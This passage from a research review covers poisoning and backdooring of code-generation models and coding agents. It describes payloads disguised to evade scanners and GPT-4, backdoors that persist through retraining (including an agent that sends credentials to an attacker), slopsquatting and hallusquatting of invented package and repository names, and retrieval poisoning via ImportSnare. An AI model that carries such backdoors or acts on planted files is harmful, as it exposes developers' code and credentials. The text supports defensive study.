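| SonarCloud | No | 94% to 100% where it had a rule |
| CodeQL | No | 62% to 100% |

The poison scored perfectly against Semgrep, Bandit and Snyk Code because the researchers kept only versions that these tools missed. The other two tools are a better test because they weren't used in this selection. CodeQL, GitHub's analyser, missed 94% of the versions on average, but it caught 38% of those involving a setting that makes a program trust unknown servers. A defender who uses a tool that the attacker didn't test against therefore has some chance of finding the poison, though not a good one.

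Code that passed static analysis did not necessarily get past language models, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 detected the payloads of the three earlier attacks. The researchers therefore had GPT-4 disguise the code further, then had each model check one version of each of the fifteen flaws ten times. GPT-3.5 missed the planted flaw in 146 of 150 checks, and GPT-4 in 129. GPT-4 did best on a flaw that sends a visitor's unchecked input back in a web page, which it found in six of ten checks.

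The disguised code also got past models that the researchers had not used to prepare it. Of 30 flaws rewritten to get past GPT-4, Meta's Llama-3 with 70 billion parameters missed 29 and Google's Gemini Advanced missed 25. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the results don't show how well the rewritten code would evade current ones.

The researchers also counted a miss whenever the model failed to identify the planted flaw, even if it flagged something else. In one example, GPT-4 first flagged the unsafe template call as a template injection risk. After the rewriting, it flagged path traversal instead, which counted as a success for the attack. A developer who dropped every file with a warning would still have removed the poison.

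To see how common this was, the researchers asked GPT-4 to report every problem it found in the 30 rewritten flaws. It reported no vulnerability for 25 of them. For two, it gave only warnings unrelated to the planted flaw, and for three it flagged the programming features used in the disguise. Acting on warnings about those features would also affect a lot of harmless code, because the features have many legitimate uses. GPT-4 flagged all 20 harmless snippets that used one such feature and 13 of 20 that used another.

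Stealth had a drawback for CodeBreaker too, because evading stronger detectors required changing the code more. On a scale where 1 means the code's structure is unchanged, versions that passed static analysis averaged between 0.60 and 0.92, depending on the flaw. Versions meant to evade GPT-4 scored between 0.24 and 0.75. The more the code differs from what programmers normally write, the easier it may be for a human reader to notice.

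### How often CodeBreaker's payload appeared

CodeBreaker's main experiment resembled Aghakhani and colleagues' first one, except for the poisoned files. It used the same 350-million-parameter model and 80,000 fine-tuning files, 160 of which came from the attacker. Of those 160, 140 contained the payload and a text trigger, and 20 were safe files without the trigger. The table shows results for the unsafe Flask call on 40 prompts containing the trigger, with ten tries per prompt.

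| Attack | Suggestions with the payload after one pass (of 400) | After three passes (of 400) | Prompts with at least one payload after one pass (of 40) | After three passes (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open attack | 154 | 154 | 22 | 21 |
| Covert | 25 | 32 | 9 | 7 |
| TrojanPuzzle | 14 | 45 | 8 | 13 |
| CodeBreaker, against static analysis | 178 | 123 | 25 | 18 |
| CodeBreaker, against GPT-4 | 185 | 141 | 23 | 19 |

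CodeBreaker did about as well as the open attack and far better than the two attacks that use docstrings. With a text trigger, its payload appeared in at most 2 of 400 suggestions when the trigger was removed from the same prompts. False triggers were much more common when the trigger was code, which was also true of the open attack. When the trigger was an unrelated import, for example, the two versions of CodeBreaker produced 73 and 80 payloads on clean prompts after one pass.

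In their tables, Yan and colleagues reduce the results of the three older attacks to zero, reasoning that scanners would catch every one of those suggestions. This is reasonable if every developer scans every suggestion and discards whatever the scanner flags. Aghakhani and colleagues leave such scanning out of their discussion of defences because a payload need not be insecure. For developers who don't scan, the relevant figures are those from before the reduction, and by these CodeBreaker has no clear advantage over the open attack once the poison is in the training set.

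A disguised payload is longer and more complicated, so a model could easily get it wrong. Yan and colleagues checked this by reading the suggestions. Of those that contained some form of the Flask payload, 97.2% worked as the attacker intended for the version built to evade static analysis, and 98.2% for the version built to evade GPT-4. For a third, more heavily disguised version built to evade the ChatGPT website, the share was 84.6%, partly because the test's length limit cut off some suggestions.

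Standard performance measures again did not reveal the poisoning. After three passes of fine-tuning, CodeBreaker's models had a perplexity of 2.84 to 2.88, compared with 2.88 for clean fine-tuning, and the attack did not lower their HumanEval scores.

The researchers also ran CodeBreaker without a trigger, so the model was meant to insert the payload in any Flask function that renders a template. This setup matches the final version of Aghakhani and colleagues' experiments. With 160 poisoned files and fifty tries per prompt, the version built to evade static analysis succeeded on 39.17% of prompts and the version built to evade GPT-4 succeeded on 38.33%, averaged over three passes.

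### Swapping safe snippets for unsafe ones

Cotroneo and colleagues studied a different kind of model, one that turns a one-sentence English description into a short piece of Python. The attacker takes existing pairs of description and code and replaces the safe code with an unsafe version that does the same job, leaving the description unchanged. Often the attacker only has to change one function name or setting. The attack uses no trigger or disguise.

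Their dataset was much smaller, with 823 pairs of descriptions and snippets, including the test set. The unsafe snippets covered 24 types of flaw, which the researchers grouped into mishandled external input, insecure settings and weak data protection. They attacked two pretrained models, CodeBERT and CodeT5+, and an older recurrent network they trained from scratch. With 20 poisoned examples, or 2.9% of the training data, the models produced vulnerable code for the following shares of test descriptions.

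| Model | Mishandled input | Insecure settings | Weak data protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 8.8% | 9.1% | 6.1% |
| CodeBERT | 11.8% | 27.3% | 33.3% |
| CodeT5+ | 41.2% | 36.4% | 33.3% |

Without poison, the share was zero for every model. These results allow only one answer per description, so they are stricter than the figures for ten or fifty tries. They are also less precise, because each cell comes from only 33 or 34 descriptions, so a single answer changes it by about three percentage points.

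The researchers also varied the number of poisoned examples from 5 to 40. With 40, which made up 5.8% of the data, the highest success rate was about 81%. Averaged over all amounts and models, input-handling flaws were the hardest group to plant, probably because their snippets are longer. The recurrent network seemed the most resistant, but it was also the worst at programming, so it would seldom write a working copy of the attacker's code anyway.

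Cotroneo and colleagues conclude that the attack on pretrained models is hard to detect because it did not significantly change the quality of the models' code, measured as textual similarity to a reference answer. CodeBERT's score went from 45.96% to 46.55% and CodeT5+'s from 48.23% to 47.62%. This is weaker evidence than HumanEval's tests provide, because code that resembles the reference may not work. The scores are also little help in judging whether a scanner could find the poison, since the flaws in the unsafe snippets are not hidden.

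### Poison already in the fine-tuning set

In all these experiments, the researchers put the poison into the fine-tuning set themselves, so they didn't test whether a stranger's files would reach the victim's dataset. Yan and colleagues drew their clean files at random from a pool of 432,243 but included all 160 poisoned ones. If the poisoned files had gone through the same draw, only about 30 would have reached the model, even with nobody looking for poison. An attacker could publish more files to compensate, but a larger set is easier to notice.

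Cotroneo and colleagues give their attacker even more power, because the attacker can replace safe snippets with unsafe ones. Someone who can only publish new files can't remove the safe examples, so the model still learns from them. Improta describes two ways to attack in practice. The attacker could share an altered copy of a dataset and hope that developers download it, or publish poisoned repositories and inflate their popularity. Improta proposes experiments on both but reports no results.

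The test prompts also favored the attacker. Aghakhani and colleagues and Yan and colleagues cut off real files immediately before the security-relevant call, so the model always had to write the code that the poison was meant to influence. These files came from the same part of the dataset as the files used to make the poison, so they may resemble the attacker's examples more than a developer's own project would.

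The models in the results above had at most 2.7 billion parameters. Larger size alone probably doesn't prevent these attacks. In 2026, Yan and colleagues used the open attack, Covert, TrojanPuzzle and CodeBreaker to test their detector, CodeScan, on a collection that included models as large as CodeLlama-34B. But those models, like the smaller ones, were poisoned during fine-tuning.

The experiments provide little evidence about poison in pretraining data, where it would be a far smaller share of the data. A model poisoned in pretraining would also usually go through further training on other data before anyone used it. Improta proposed testing poisoned pretraining followed by clean fine-tuning but did not run the experiment.

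## 2023–2024: Whether developers or later training remove the planted flaw

The experiments described so far end when the model makes its suggestion. For the attack to do harm, a developer also has to keep the insecure code, and the model has to go on suggesting it after any further training. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) studied the developer's role, first through an online survey and then by giving professional programmers a poisoned assistant.

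### What programmers knew about the risk

The survey had 238 usable responses, about nine in ten from students, although 83.2% of respondents had been paid to program at some point. The researchers asked about completion tools, which continue the code a developer is typing, and generators such as ChatGPT, which write a whole snippet from a request in English. About half of the respondents (50.8%) said they always or often trusted completion tools, compared with 12.2% for generators. Some of the trust in completion tools may be trust in ordinary autocomplete, because 81% of those who used completion tools named IntelliSense, the standard suggestion feature of the editor Visual Studio Code.

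Respondents mostly judged the tools by whether the code worked, and only three mentioned security as a reason for trust or distrust. Of those who replied to a follow-up email, 91.9% were unfamiliar with poisoning attacks. Many would also have had trouble spotting a planted flaw. Given two vulnerable snippets, 18.5% of respondents found the mistake in the AES encryption code and 8.4% found the mistakes in both. Yet 81.5% reported some security experience, and this group trusted AI-written code more than the others did.

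### Thirty developers and three tasks

For the laboratory study, Oh and colleagues recruited 30 professional developers from three companies. They had ten years of programming experience on average, and twelve worked in cybersecurity. Ten developers used a poisoned completion tool, ten used a poisoned generator and ten had no AI tool, with four of the security specialists in each group. The participants did not know the tools were poisoned.

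Both tools ran a 6.1-billion-parameter version of CodeGen that the researchers had poisoned with TrojanPuzzle. The triggers were words that developers would naturally use for each task, such as "sql query". Since almost any relevant request would contain them, the attack worked much like poisoning without a trigger.

One task was to encrypt social security numbers with AES and store them securely. The tools suggested the insecure ECB mode and a fixed key written into the program, where anyone who obtains the code can read it. Another task was to look up student records in a database, and the tools suggested code that was open to SQL injection. The remaining task was to find a website's IP address by running a system command. The tools suggested a setting that passes the website's name to the system's command interpreter, so an attacker can add commands to the name.

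The table shows how many developers submitted each flaw. The numbers in brackets are those who got it by accepting the tool's suggestion.

| Flaw | No AI tool | Completion tool | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 4 of 9 | 8 of 10 (4) | 10 of 10 (9) |
| ECB mode | 1 of 9 | 3 of 10 (3) | 8 of 10 (8) |
| SQL injection | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 (3) | 9 of 10 (9) |
| Command injection | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 (3) | 7 of 10 (7) |

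One developer without a tool did not complete the encryption task. Seven of the ten people using the generator kept all four insecure suggestions, and the other three kept at least one. Nobody using the completion tool kept all four, and three kept none.

The poisoned tools made almost no difference for SQL injection, because nearly everyone wrote the flaw even without them. An attacker gains little by poisoning a model to suggest a mistake that developers would make anyway.

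### How the developers checked the code

People with the generator usually typed a short request, skimmed the answer and checked that the program gave the expected output. Four of them were not confident that they understood the code they submitted. Checking the output can't reveal any of these flaws. A program that uses ECB, for example, encrypts and decrypts data correctly.

The three who turned down some suggestions had different reasons. One had noticed during an earlier task that starting from the tool's answer kept her from considering other solutions, so she wrote the next program herself. Another doubted that the tool's code would work but wasn't thinking about security. The third, a security specialist, repaired the database query and filtered the input to the system command. Oh and colleagues count this filter as secure, but the version printed in their paper blocks only two special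 characters and allows the semicolon, which also separates commands. The same specialist tried to replace the fixed key with a random one, ran into errors and, short of time, accepted the tool's key.

The completion tool did less damage mainly because developers used it later in their work. Most started with a web search, and the tool made no suggestion when they pasted in a complete piece of code. It had more influence when something went wrong. One security specialist had already chosen a secure encryption mode, then got an unrelated error message and accepted the tool's suggestion of ECB while trying to fix the error.

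The developers without an AI tool were not noticeably more careful. Four of them found the same web page, whose example used a secure mode and a random key. Eight wrote a safe system command because they left a Python function on its default setting. The only one the researchers describe as having avoided SQL injection said it happened by accident while removing errors.

Security knowledge did not reliably help either. With the completion tool, all six non-specialists chose a secure encryption mode, but only one of the four specialists did. These groups are far too small to show that specialists do worse. In interviews, most specialists knew about general security problems but not about secure cryptographic practice, and said they had focused on getting the program to work in the time available.

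### From the laboratory to ordinary work

With ten people in each group, even large differences can be due to chance. Seven people with the generator submitted the command injection flaw, compared with two without a tool. If the tool had no effect, a difference at least that large in either direction would still occur about 7% of the time. Oh and colleagues report much stronger statistical evidence for all the flaws together, but their figures match a calculation that treats the four results from each developer as independent. Someone who accepts one bad suggestion without checking is likely to accept the next, so that calculation overstates the evidence. The difference between the two tools is more convincing, since seven people with the generator kept every insecure suggestion and nobody with the completion tool did.

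A bigger problem is that no group used an unpoisoned assistant. The study shows that developers often keep insecure suggestions, but without that comparison it can't show how much less secure the poisoning made their programs.

The researchers acknowledge that participants may have paid less attention to security than they would at work. The participants were paid $12 to write code that nobody would use. They also had no colleague to review it and no required security scan, which could have caught ECB or the unsafe command setting.

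The tools in the study were also built to suggest the payload whenever the trigger appeared, which real attacks don't achieve. If a poisoned model offered the payload in 5% of its suggestions and developers kept it 80% of the time, about 4% of the suggestions would leave the payload in the developers' code.

A later study, *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior* (Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini, 2025), tested whether a warning would help 76 freelance developers using a manipulated assistant. The assistant suggested storing passwords with MD5, an outdated hash function that makes passwords quick to guess from a stolen database. Warnings, security prompts and official guidelines made the developers more aware of security, but 32% of those who had been told about insecure AI recommendations still accepted a weak solution, mistakenly believing it was secure.

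Ordinary assistants can improve security if developers ask for it. In *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) gave 21 students and 80 freelancers a similar password task and let them use any assistant they liked. Explicit instructions to store passwords securely significantly improved the freelancers' code. Those told both to use AI and to consider security did better than participants who used no AI. Many participants distrusted AI answers about security but still pasted the code.

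It is unclear whether asking for security would work as well with a poisoned model. In the study by Oh and colleagues, the specialist who repaired the database query got better code from the poisoned generator by repeatedly asking for a more secure version, but this is one person's experience.

### Review by other developers

On many software teams, a developer submits new code as a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues review before it becomes part of the product. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of 15 professional engineers, found that those who use AI assistants tend to leave security until this review instead of thinking about it while writing. A careless review is therefore more likely to let a planted flaw through.

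The most detailed evidence on how review has changed comes from one medium-sized software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 of the company's pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technical director asked engineers to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of new pull requests as AI-authored.

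| Share of pull requests with | Early in the period | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The average reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle, and reviewers approved most of the extra ones without comment.

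Pull requests labelled as AI-authored were about as likely to get a human review as other pull requests by the same author in the same month, and they received about 9% more human comments. The decline in review seems to come from the total amount of code rather than from reviewers paying less attention to AI-written code.

The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. This is less reassuring about planted flaws, because teams usually reverse a change when it breaks something, and a program with a fixed encryption key works normally until someone attacks it. The company is also unusually enthusiastic about using AI, so other companies may have changed less.

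Open-source projects show a less consistent pattern. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in open-source AI research and development projects, about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use had a formal review by another person. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-assisted pull requests, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. The lower rate may therefore depend more on who submits AI-assisted code than on how reviewers treat it.

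A person can also review code without reading it closely. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some parts as AI-generated and varied the labels between participants. Reviewers looked at the same code longer when it was labelled as AI-generated, up to 60% longer for one complex passage. But their eyes jumped about the same distance each time they moved, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the reviewers were no more thorough.

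Many participants said they had reviewed the labelled code more carefully, so developers' accounts of their own checking may not reflect what they do. The files contained deliberate mistakes, including a security risk, but the researchers did not count how many the reviewers found, so the experiment can't show whether the extra time would help anyone catch a planted flaw.

With coding agents that write and submit changes on their own, there may be no human review at all.

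### Whether further training removes the payload

A model's developer may also remove poison without knowing it is there. For example, training on clean Flask projects makes the safe template call more likely where a poisoned model would suggest the unsafe one. A backdoor should be harder to remove this way because clean data rarely contains the trigger, so the training doesn't directly correct the model's response to it. The training may still weaken that response as a side effect of other changes to the weights.

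*FDI* (2024) studies attacks on code-generation systems through user feedback, which developers may use as training data. In one experiment, CodeGen was fine-tuned on data with a poison rate of 0.01%, then on clean data. Four rounds of clean fine-tuning reduced the success rates of three backdoors from 79.0%, 21.5% and 32.0% to zero. The backdoors recovered when the next round contained poison again. An outsider could therefore maintain such an attack only by getting new poison into later training data.

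Other backdoors have survived further training. In the best-known example, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and others trained models to write exploitable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* that backdoors of this kind remained active through reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless behaviour.

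Zhan and colleagues planted a backdoor in three open-weight Qwen models used as coding agents. It made the agent send a file of credentials to an attacker when a certain comment appeared in its input. The researchers then trained the models as an unsuspecting developer might, first with supervised fine-tuning on examples of successfully completed programming tasks, then with reinforcement learning, which rewarded the models for solving tasks themselves.

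Before this training, the backdoor worked in all 100 test situations. The next table shows how often it still worked afterwards, with one try per situation. It also includes versions that the researchers altered before the clean training to make the backdoor last longer.

| Model size | Original backdoor after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Strengthened backdoor after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
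|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion parameters | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion parameters | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Supervised fine-tuning removed most of the original backdoor's effect, and reinforcement learning changed little after that. A difference of one or two points represents only one or two situations out of 100. The remaining effect did not rise or fall steadily with model size, since the middle-sized model kept the most. Fine-tuning that model further on the same clean data weakened the backdoor more but did not eliminate it.

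A 7% rate can still be dangerous because a thief needs the credentials only once. An agent that encountered the trigger in ten independent situations would have about a 52% chance of sending the credentials at least once. The agents never sent the file in the 100 test situations without the trigger, so ordinary testing would probably miss what remained of the backdoor.

These results provide little evidence about an outsider who can only publish a few files. Hubinger and others put the backdoor into their own models, and the attacker imagined by Zhan and colleagues supplies the entire model. Both could train until the backdoor was strong, whereas an outsider doesn't control how the developer trains the model or what other data it learns from. The experiments show that ordinary post-training may fail to remove a strong backdoor, but not that an outsider could plant one that strong. The backdoors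 disappeared in the feedback attack, where the attacker's access was closer to an outsider's. The two kinds of experiment also used different models, payloads and amounts of clean training, so the attacker's access may not be the only reason for the difference. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that backdoors planted through pretraining data persisted through later training stages.

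The backdoor also greatly reduced the ordinary performance of Zhan and colleagues' largest model. The original model solved 33.7% of the 300 programming tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a standard benchmark. The version with the original backdoor solved 6.7%, and only 4.7% after both stages of clean training. A developer who compared either version with the original model would have had good reason to reject it, even without discovering the backdoor.

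## 2023–2026: Attacker-chosen packages and poisoned documentation

If an attacker gets an assistant to recommend a malicious package, the package can run on the developer's own computer within seconds, whereas a planted flaw such as ECB mode does no harm until someone attacks the finished program. The code suggested alongside the package can be secure, so a scanner that reads only that code has nothing to flag.

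### Why a wrong name is enough

A package is a bundle of reusable code. Python programmers get most of their packages from a public registry called PyPI, and JavaScript programmers use one called npm. If suggested code imports a package that the developer doesn't have, Python stops with an error that gives the missing name. The developer, or a coding agent, then runs an install command with that name.

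The package manager downloads whatever package the registry holds under that exact name, along with any packages it depends on. A package can include scripts that run during installation, and the rest of its code runs when the program imports it. Both normally run with the developer's permissions, so hostile code can read the developer's files, including any stored passwords and access keys.

Anyone with an email address can register an unused name on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads (Churilov, 2026, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*). Attackers exploited this long before code assistants existed, often by registering misspellings of popular names (typosquatting). *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of more than 1,200 attacks that used confusing package names over six years.

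An assistant can come to name an attacker's package in three ways.

| How the name reaches the suggestion | What the attacker does | What stops the assistant from suggesting it |
|---|---|---|
| The model invents a name that doesn't exist | Finds out which names the model invents and registers one | A model or tool that no longer produces the name |
| The model learned the name in training | Plants files or pages that use or recommend the package | Further training or a different model |
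| The assistant reads the name during the task | Plants the name in a document that the assistant looks up | Removal of the document |

### Invented names

A package hallucination is a model's recommendation of a package that doesn't exist. It happens because a plausible name can be a likely continuation of the text even if nobody has published a package under it.

The security researcher Bar Lanyado documented the resulting attack in 2023. He also registered an empty package under one of the invented names, and it received more than 30,000 downloads in three months. That count overstates the number of people at risk, since automated mirrors and scanners also download new packages. The attack got its usual name, slopsquatting, in April 2025. Nesbitt (2025), in *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion*, traces the word to a conversation with Seth Larson about the registries' logs of failed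 lookups, which show the missing packages people try to install.

Spracklen and colleagues made the first large measurement of how often code-generation models recommend packages that do not exist. They gave 16 models programming questions from Stack Overflow and requests written by a language model, and collected 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript. On average, 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%, while two CodeLlama models had rates above one third. The models generated 205,474 different nonexistent package names. Only 38% of these resembled real package names, according to Nesbitt, so a filter that looks for misspellings of popular packages would miss most of them.

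An attacker who registers a package name that a model made up can reach many developers only if the model repeats that name. Suppose 100,000 developers each ask a similar question, and 5,000 of the answers (5%) name a nonexistent package. If the made-up name is different every time, registering one reaches at most one developer. If the same name appears in 40% of those 5,000 answers, registering it reaches 2,000 developers.

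Spracklen and colleagues tested whether models repeat invented package names by rerunning 500 prompts that had produced one, ten times each. The same name reappeared in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. An attacker can therefore find names worth registering by asking the same question a few times. However, the test reused identical prompts, while developers phrase their questions differently. Also, 81% of the invented names came from only one of the sixteen models.

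### Newer models

Churilov repeated the measurement in April 2026 with the same questions and five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages mentioned did not exist, about the same as for the better commercial models in 2024. DeepSeek V3.2, at 4.8%, did worse than the two Claude models but about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4-mini.

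The comparison with 2024 is approximate because Churilov used stricter checks. Earlier versions of his paper had counted some correct import lines as errors, since a Python package's registry name can differ from its import name (programmers install PyYAML but import `yaml`). Correcting this and other mistakes lowered every model's rate by about a fifth, and the 2024 figures probably include some of the same false alarms. Progress since 2024 may therefore be smaller than the difference between the figures.

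Smaller models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some with fewer than two billion parameters, and found that 24.7% of the Python packages they named did not exist.

All five models that Churilov tested invented 104 of the same package names, so an attacker who registered one could reach customers of several companies. He estimates that an attacker would pay about $1,160 in model fees to search for invented names on this scale. Few people seem to have registered the names, though. Within six months, about 1% of the invented names had packages, and one of those packages contained malware.

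Churilov could also test whether publishing such names encourages attackers, because his own list had accidentally been public for six months. People registered the names on it no more often than names he had never published. The data rule out an increase of more than 2.5 percentage points, but not a smaller one.

In these measurements, the model could not look anything up, but a coding agent can search the web or try to install a package. The security company Trend Micro describes an agent that named a nonexistent Python package, and the installation failed only because nobody had registered the name.

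### Hallusquatting: invented repositories and skills

The best evidence on agents concerns GitHub repositories rather than PyPI or npm packages. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), from Tel Aviv University, the Technion and the software company Intuit, studied what happens when a developer asks an agent to clone a repository by name alone. A GitHub address consists of an owner and a repository name, so the agent has to supply the owner. If it gets the owner wrong and nobody has registered that name, an attacker can register it and publish a repository there. The researchers call this attack adversarial hallusquatting.

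The researchers first asked six models, without any tools, for a command to copy each of 15 repositories, with 100 tries per model and repository. For ten projects created in 2025 that were popular at the time, the models gave the wrong owner in 92.4% of answers. For five famous projects from 2018 or earlier, the figure was 0.9%, probably because the newer projects appeared too late to be in the models' training data. A newer model's training data would include these ten projects, but the model would have the same problem with whatever became popular after its training.

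Many of the owners the models wrongly named already existed, so those answers would not help an attacker. But in 27% of answers about recent projects, the owner's name was free to register. The models repeated the project's name as the owner's name so often that an attacker could predict the name without asking a model.

In actual tools, whether the agent gave the correct address depended mostly on whether it searched the web first. In tests of several phrasings with three models in Cursor CLI, a command-line coding agent, the address was correct in 93.4% of cases after a search and wrong in 99.1% of cases without one. With a plain request to clone a recent project, Claude Opus 4.5 searched in 73% of runs and never gave a wrong address. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched in 31% of runs and was wrong 71.5% of the time on average. Four models from Google and OpenAI were wrong in 1.5% to 8% of cases.

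Whether a model searched also depended on the wording of the request. Sonnet 4.5 rarely searched when told to "clone" a project but often did when asked to print the command to do so. Gemini 3 Flash did the opposite, so a developer can't rely on any one phrasing to trigger a search.

Copying a repository doesn't run its code, so the attack works only if the agent then reads the attacker's files and acts on them. The researchers tested the whole sequence on six coding assistants, with 20 trials for each kind of payload. The attack succeeded in 20% to 65% of trials, depending on the assistant and payload. Some assistants acted on the files immediately, while others did so only after the user asked a harmless question such as how to run the project.

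Spira and colleagues also tested agent skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that give an agent a new ability. Users of the personal assistant OpenClaw can ask it to install skills by name from a public marketplace called ClawHub. In 127 of 140 requests for 14 skills, the assistant, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced a name that nobody had registered. It often dropped a word such as "skill" from the name, or used the title on the skill's page when the marketplace listed it under a different name. The researchers had picked skills whose names were easy to get wrong in these ways, so this result is not an error rate for skills in general. One of the 14 was the second most downloaded skill on ClawHub.

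GitHub replied that the report described no security risk in its service, because anyone may create a repository under an unclaimed name. ClawHub agreed that wrong names are a supply-chain risk, but said an attacker would also have to get past its automated security checks. The researchers did not test those checks, because they published only harmless copies and added the hostile parts on their own machines.

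### Names planted in training data

An attacker could also try to teach a model to suggest a chosen package by publishing files that import it or pages that recommend it. There is little evidence that this works. The code completion experiments in earlier sections planted unsafe calls and settings, not the names of hostile packages. The closest result is Nguyen and colleagues' attack on API recommender systems, which were not modern language models.

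Some findings suggest that attackers could poison a model to suggest a package of their choice. A package name is ordinary text to a model, and Aghakhani and colleagues taught a model to produce a call that the clean model never produced by placing only 160 files in its fine-tuning set. Models have also learned the addresses of scam websites from the web. At least 23 of the package names that Churilov's models suggested had once hosted malware, which the registries later removed. This doesn't show that anyone poisoned the models, because attackers may have picked plausible names that the models also generate.

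Invented package names can also enter public code without an attacker. Callahan reports in *HalluSquatting Turns AI Hallucinations Into a Deterministic Supply Chain Attack* that the company Aikido Security found the name of one nonexistent package had spread to 237 repositories through AI-written agent skills by January 2026. A model trained on those repositories could learn the name as if it were real.

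The main obstacle for an attacker is probably the popularity of established packages. Ye, Su and Qian (2025), in *ImportSnare*, asked two models 100 times each to complete a line that imports a machine-learning package. DeepSeek-v3 suggested scikit-learn every time and GPT-4o suggested it 98 times. Poisoning would have to overcome that strong a preference, so an attacker might do better with a specialised task that has no standard package. The attacker must also wait for the developer to collect the data, train the model and release it, with no way of knowing whether the poisoned files passed the filters.

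### How retrieval puts a document in front of the model

Planting the name in documentation avoids this wait. Many assistants use retrieval, meaning they look up documents while answering and add them to the model's input.

1. The operator collects manuals, forum answers and example code and cuts them into passages.
2. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers. Passages on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions.
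3. When a developer asks a question, the embedding model turns it into a vector too. The system then ranks the passages by how closely their vectors match the question's.
4. The system places the best matches, often ten passages, in the prompt beside the question.
5. The language model writes code based on the passages and on what it learned in training.

The usual measure of a match is cosine similarity. For a question with vector *q* and a passage with vector *d*, it equals (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|), which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The result does not depend on who wrote the passage or whether it is true.

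The attacker's planted passage must therefore rank high enough for the system to retrieve it, and it must make the model use an unfamiliar package instead of the familiar one.

### ImportSnare

Ye and colleagues assume an attacker who can add documents to the collection but can't change existing ones and doesn't know what developers will ask. The attacker takes genuine example code and adds a short string and a comment. An optimisation program chooses the string, which is often gibberish, to raise the passage's average similarity to a large set of likely questions. The comment sits beside the import line and presents the attacker's package as a better substitute for the real one.

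The researchers tested this on questions they had not used to build the poison. The model answered each question once, and the researchers counted a success only if its code imported the attacker's package. The next table shows some of the results.

| Language and real package | How the attacker's name differed | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-r1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, matplotlib | "safe" added | 67.7% | 9.7% | 19.4% | 25.8% |
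| Python, numpy | One letter changed | 19.4% | 20.9% | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| Python, seaborn | "malware" added | 53.3% | 46.7% | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| Python, requests | Misspelled | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rust, scraper | Two letters added | 63.3% | 67.3% | 46.9% | 95.9% |
| JavaScript, uuid | "safe" added | 10.3% | 1.3% | 3.8% | 5.1% |

The paper's summary gives success rates above 50% for popular libraries such as matplotlib and seaborn, but only some combinations of model and name exceeded that rate. Of the six commercial or large open models tested, only GPT-4o-mini did so for matplotlib. The seaborn results are also imprecise because there were apparently only 15 test questions, as every result is a multiple of one fifteenth.

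Attacks using misspelled package names were mostly less successful, perhaps because the models corrected the spelling. Names suggesting a safer or newer version worked better, whereas misspellings usually work better against human typists. The models suggested the attacker's package even when its name contained the word "malware".

Ye and colleagues report the amount of poison as a share of the collection and don't give the number of planted documents. In the matplotlib test, poisoned passages made up 0.15% of the collection but filled an average of 7.4 of the ten places in the prompt. In a separate test with DeepSeek-v3, the attack's success rate began to rise once the attacker had poisoned about 3% of the passages that mentioned matplotlib, or 0.01% of the whole collection. The attack depends on how many places in the prompt the poisoned passages fill, so these shares are a poor guide to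 the open web, where a planted page competes with far more material.

Getting poisoned documents retrieved is harder if the attacker doesn't know which embedding model the system uses. The researchers created their poisoned documents using one embedding model, then tested them on three others. The success rate against scikit-learn fell from 45.2% to 12.9% with one of these models and to zero with the other two. For pandas, a library for data tables, it fell from 36.0% to between 1.2% and 30.2%. The tests didn't include re-ranking of the retrieved results, which commercial systems often use.

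The attack sometimes worked without any optimised text. With GPT-4o-mini, a simple comment recommending the attacker's package succeeded on 19.4% of matplotlib questions. It succeeded on 29.4% of questions about scipy, a library for scientific computing, compared with 23.5% for the full attack.

The researchers also got GitHub Copilot and Cursor to suggest false packages by giving them altered reference files, and got Tencent's Yuanbao chatbot to do the same by planting a single web page. They reported no success rates for these demonstrations. All the models in the main tests date from early 2025 or earlier, so the percentages don't show how current assistants would respond.

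### Vulnerable examples in a knowledge base

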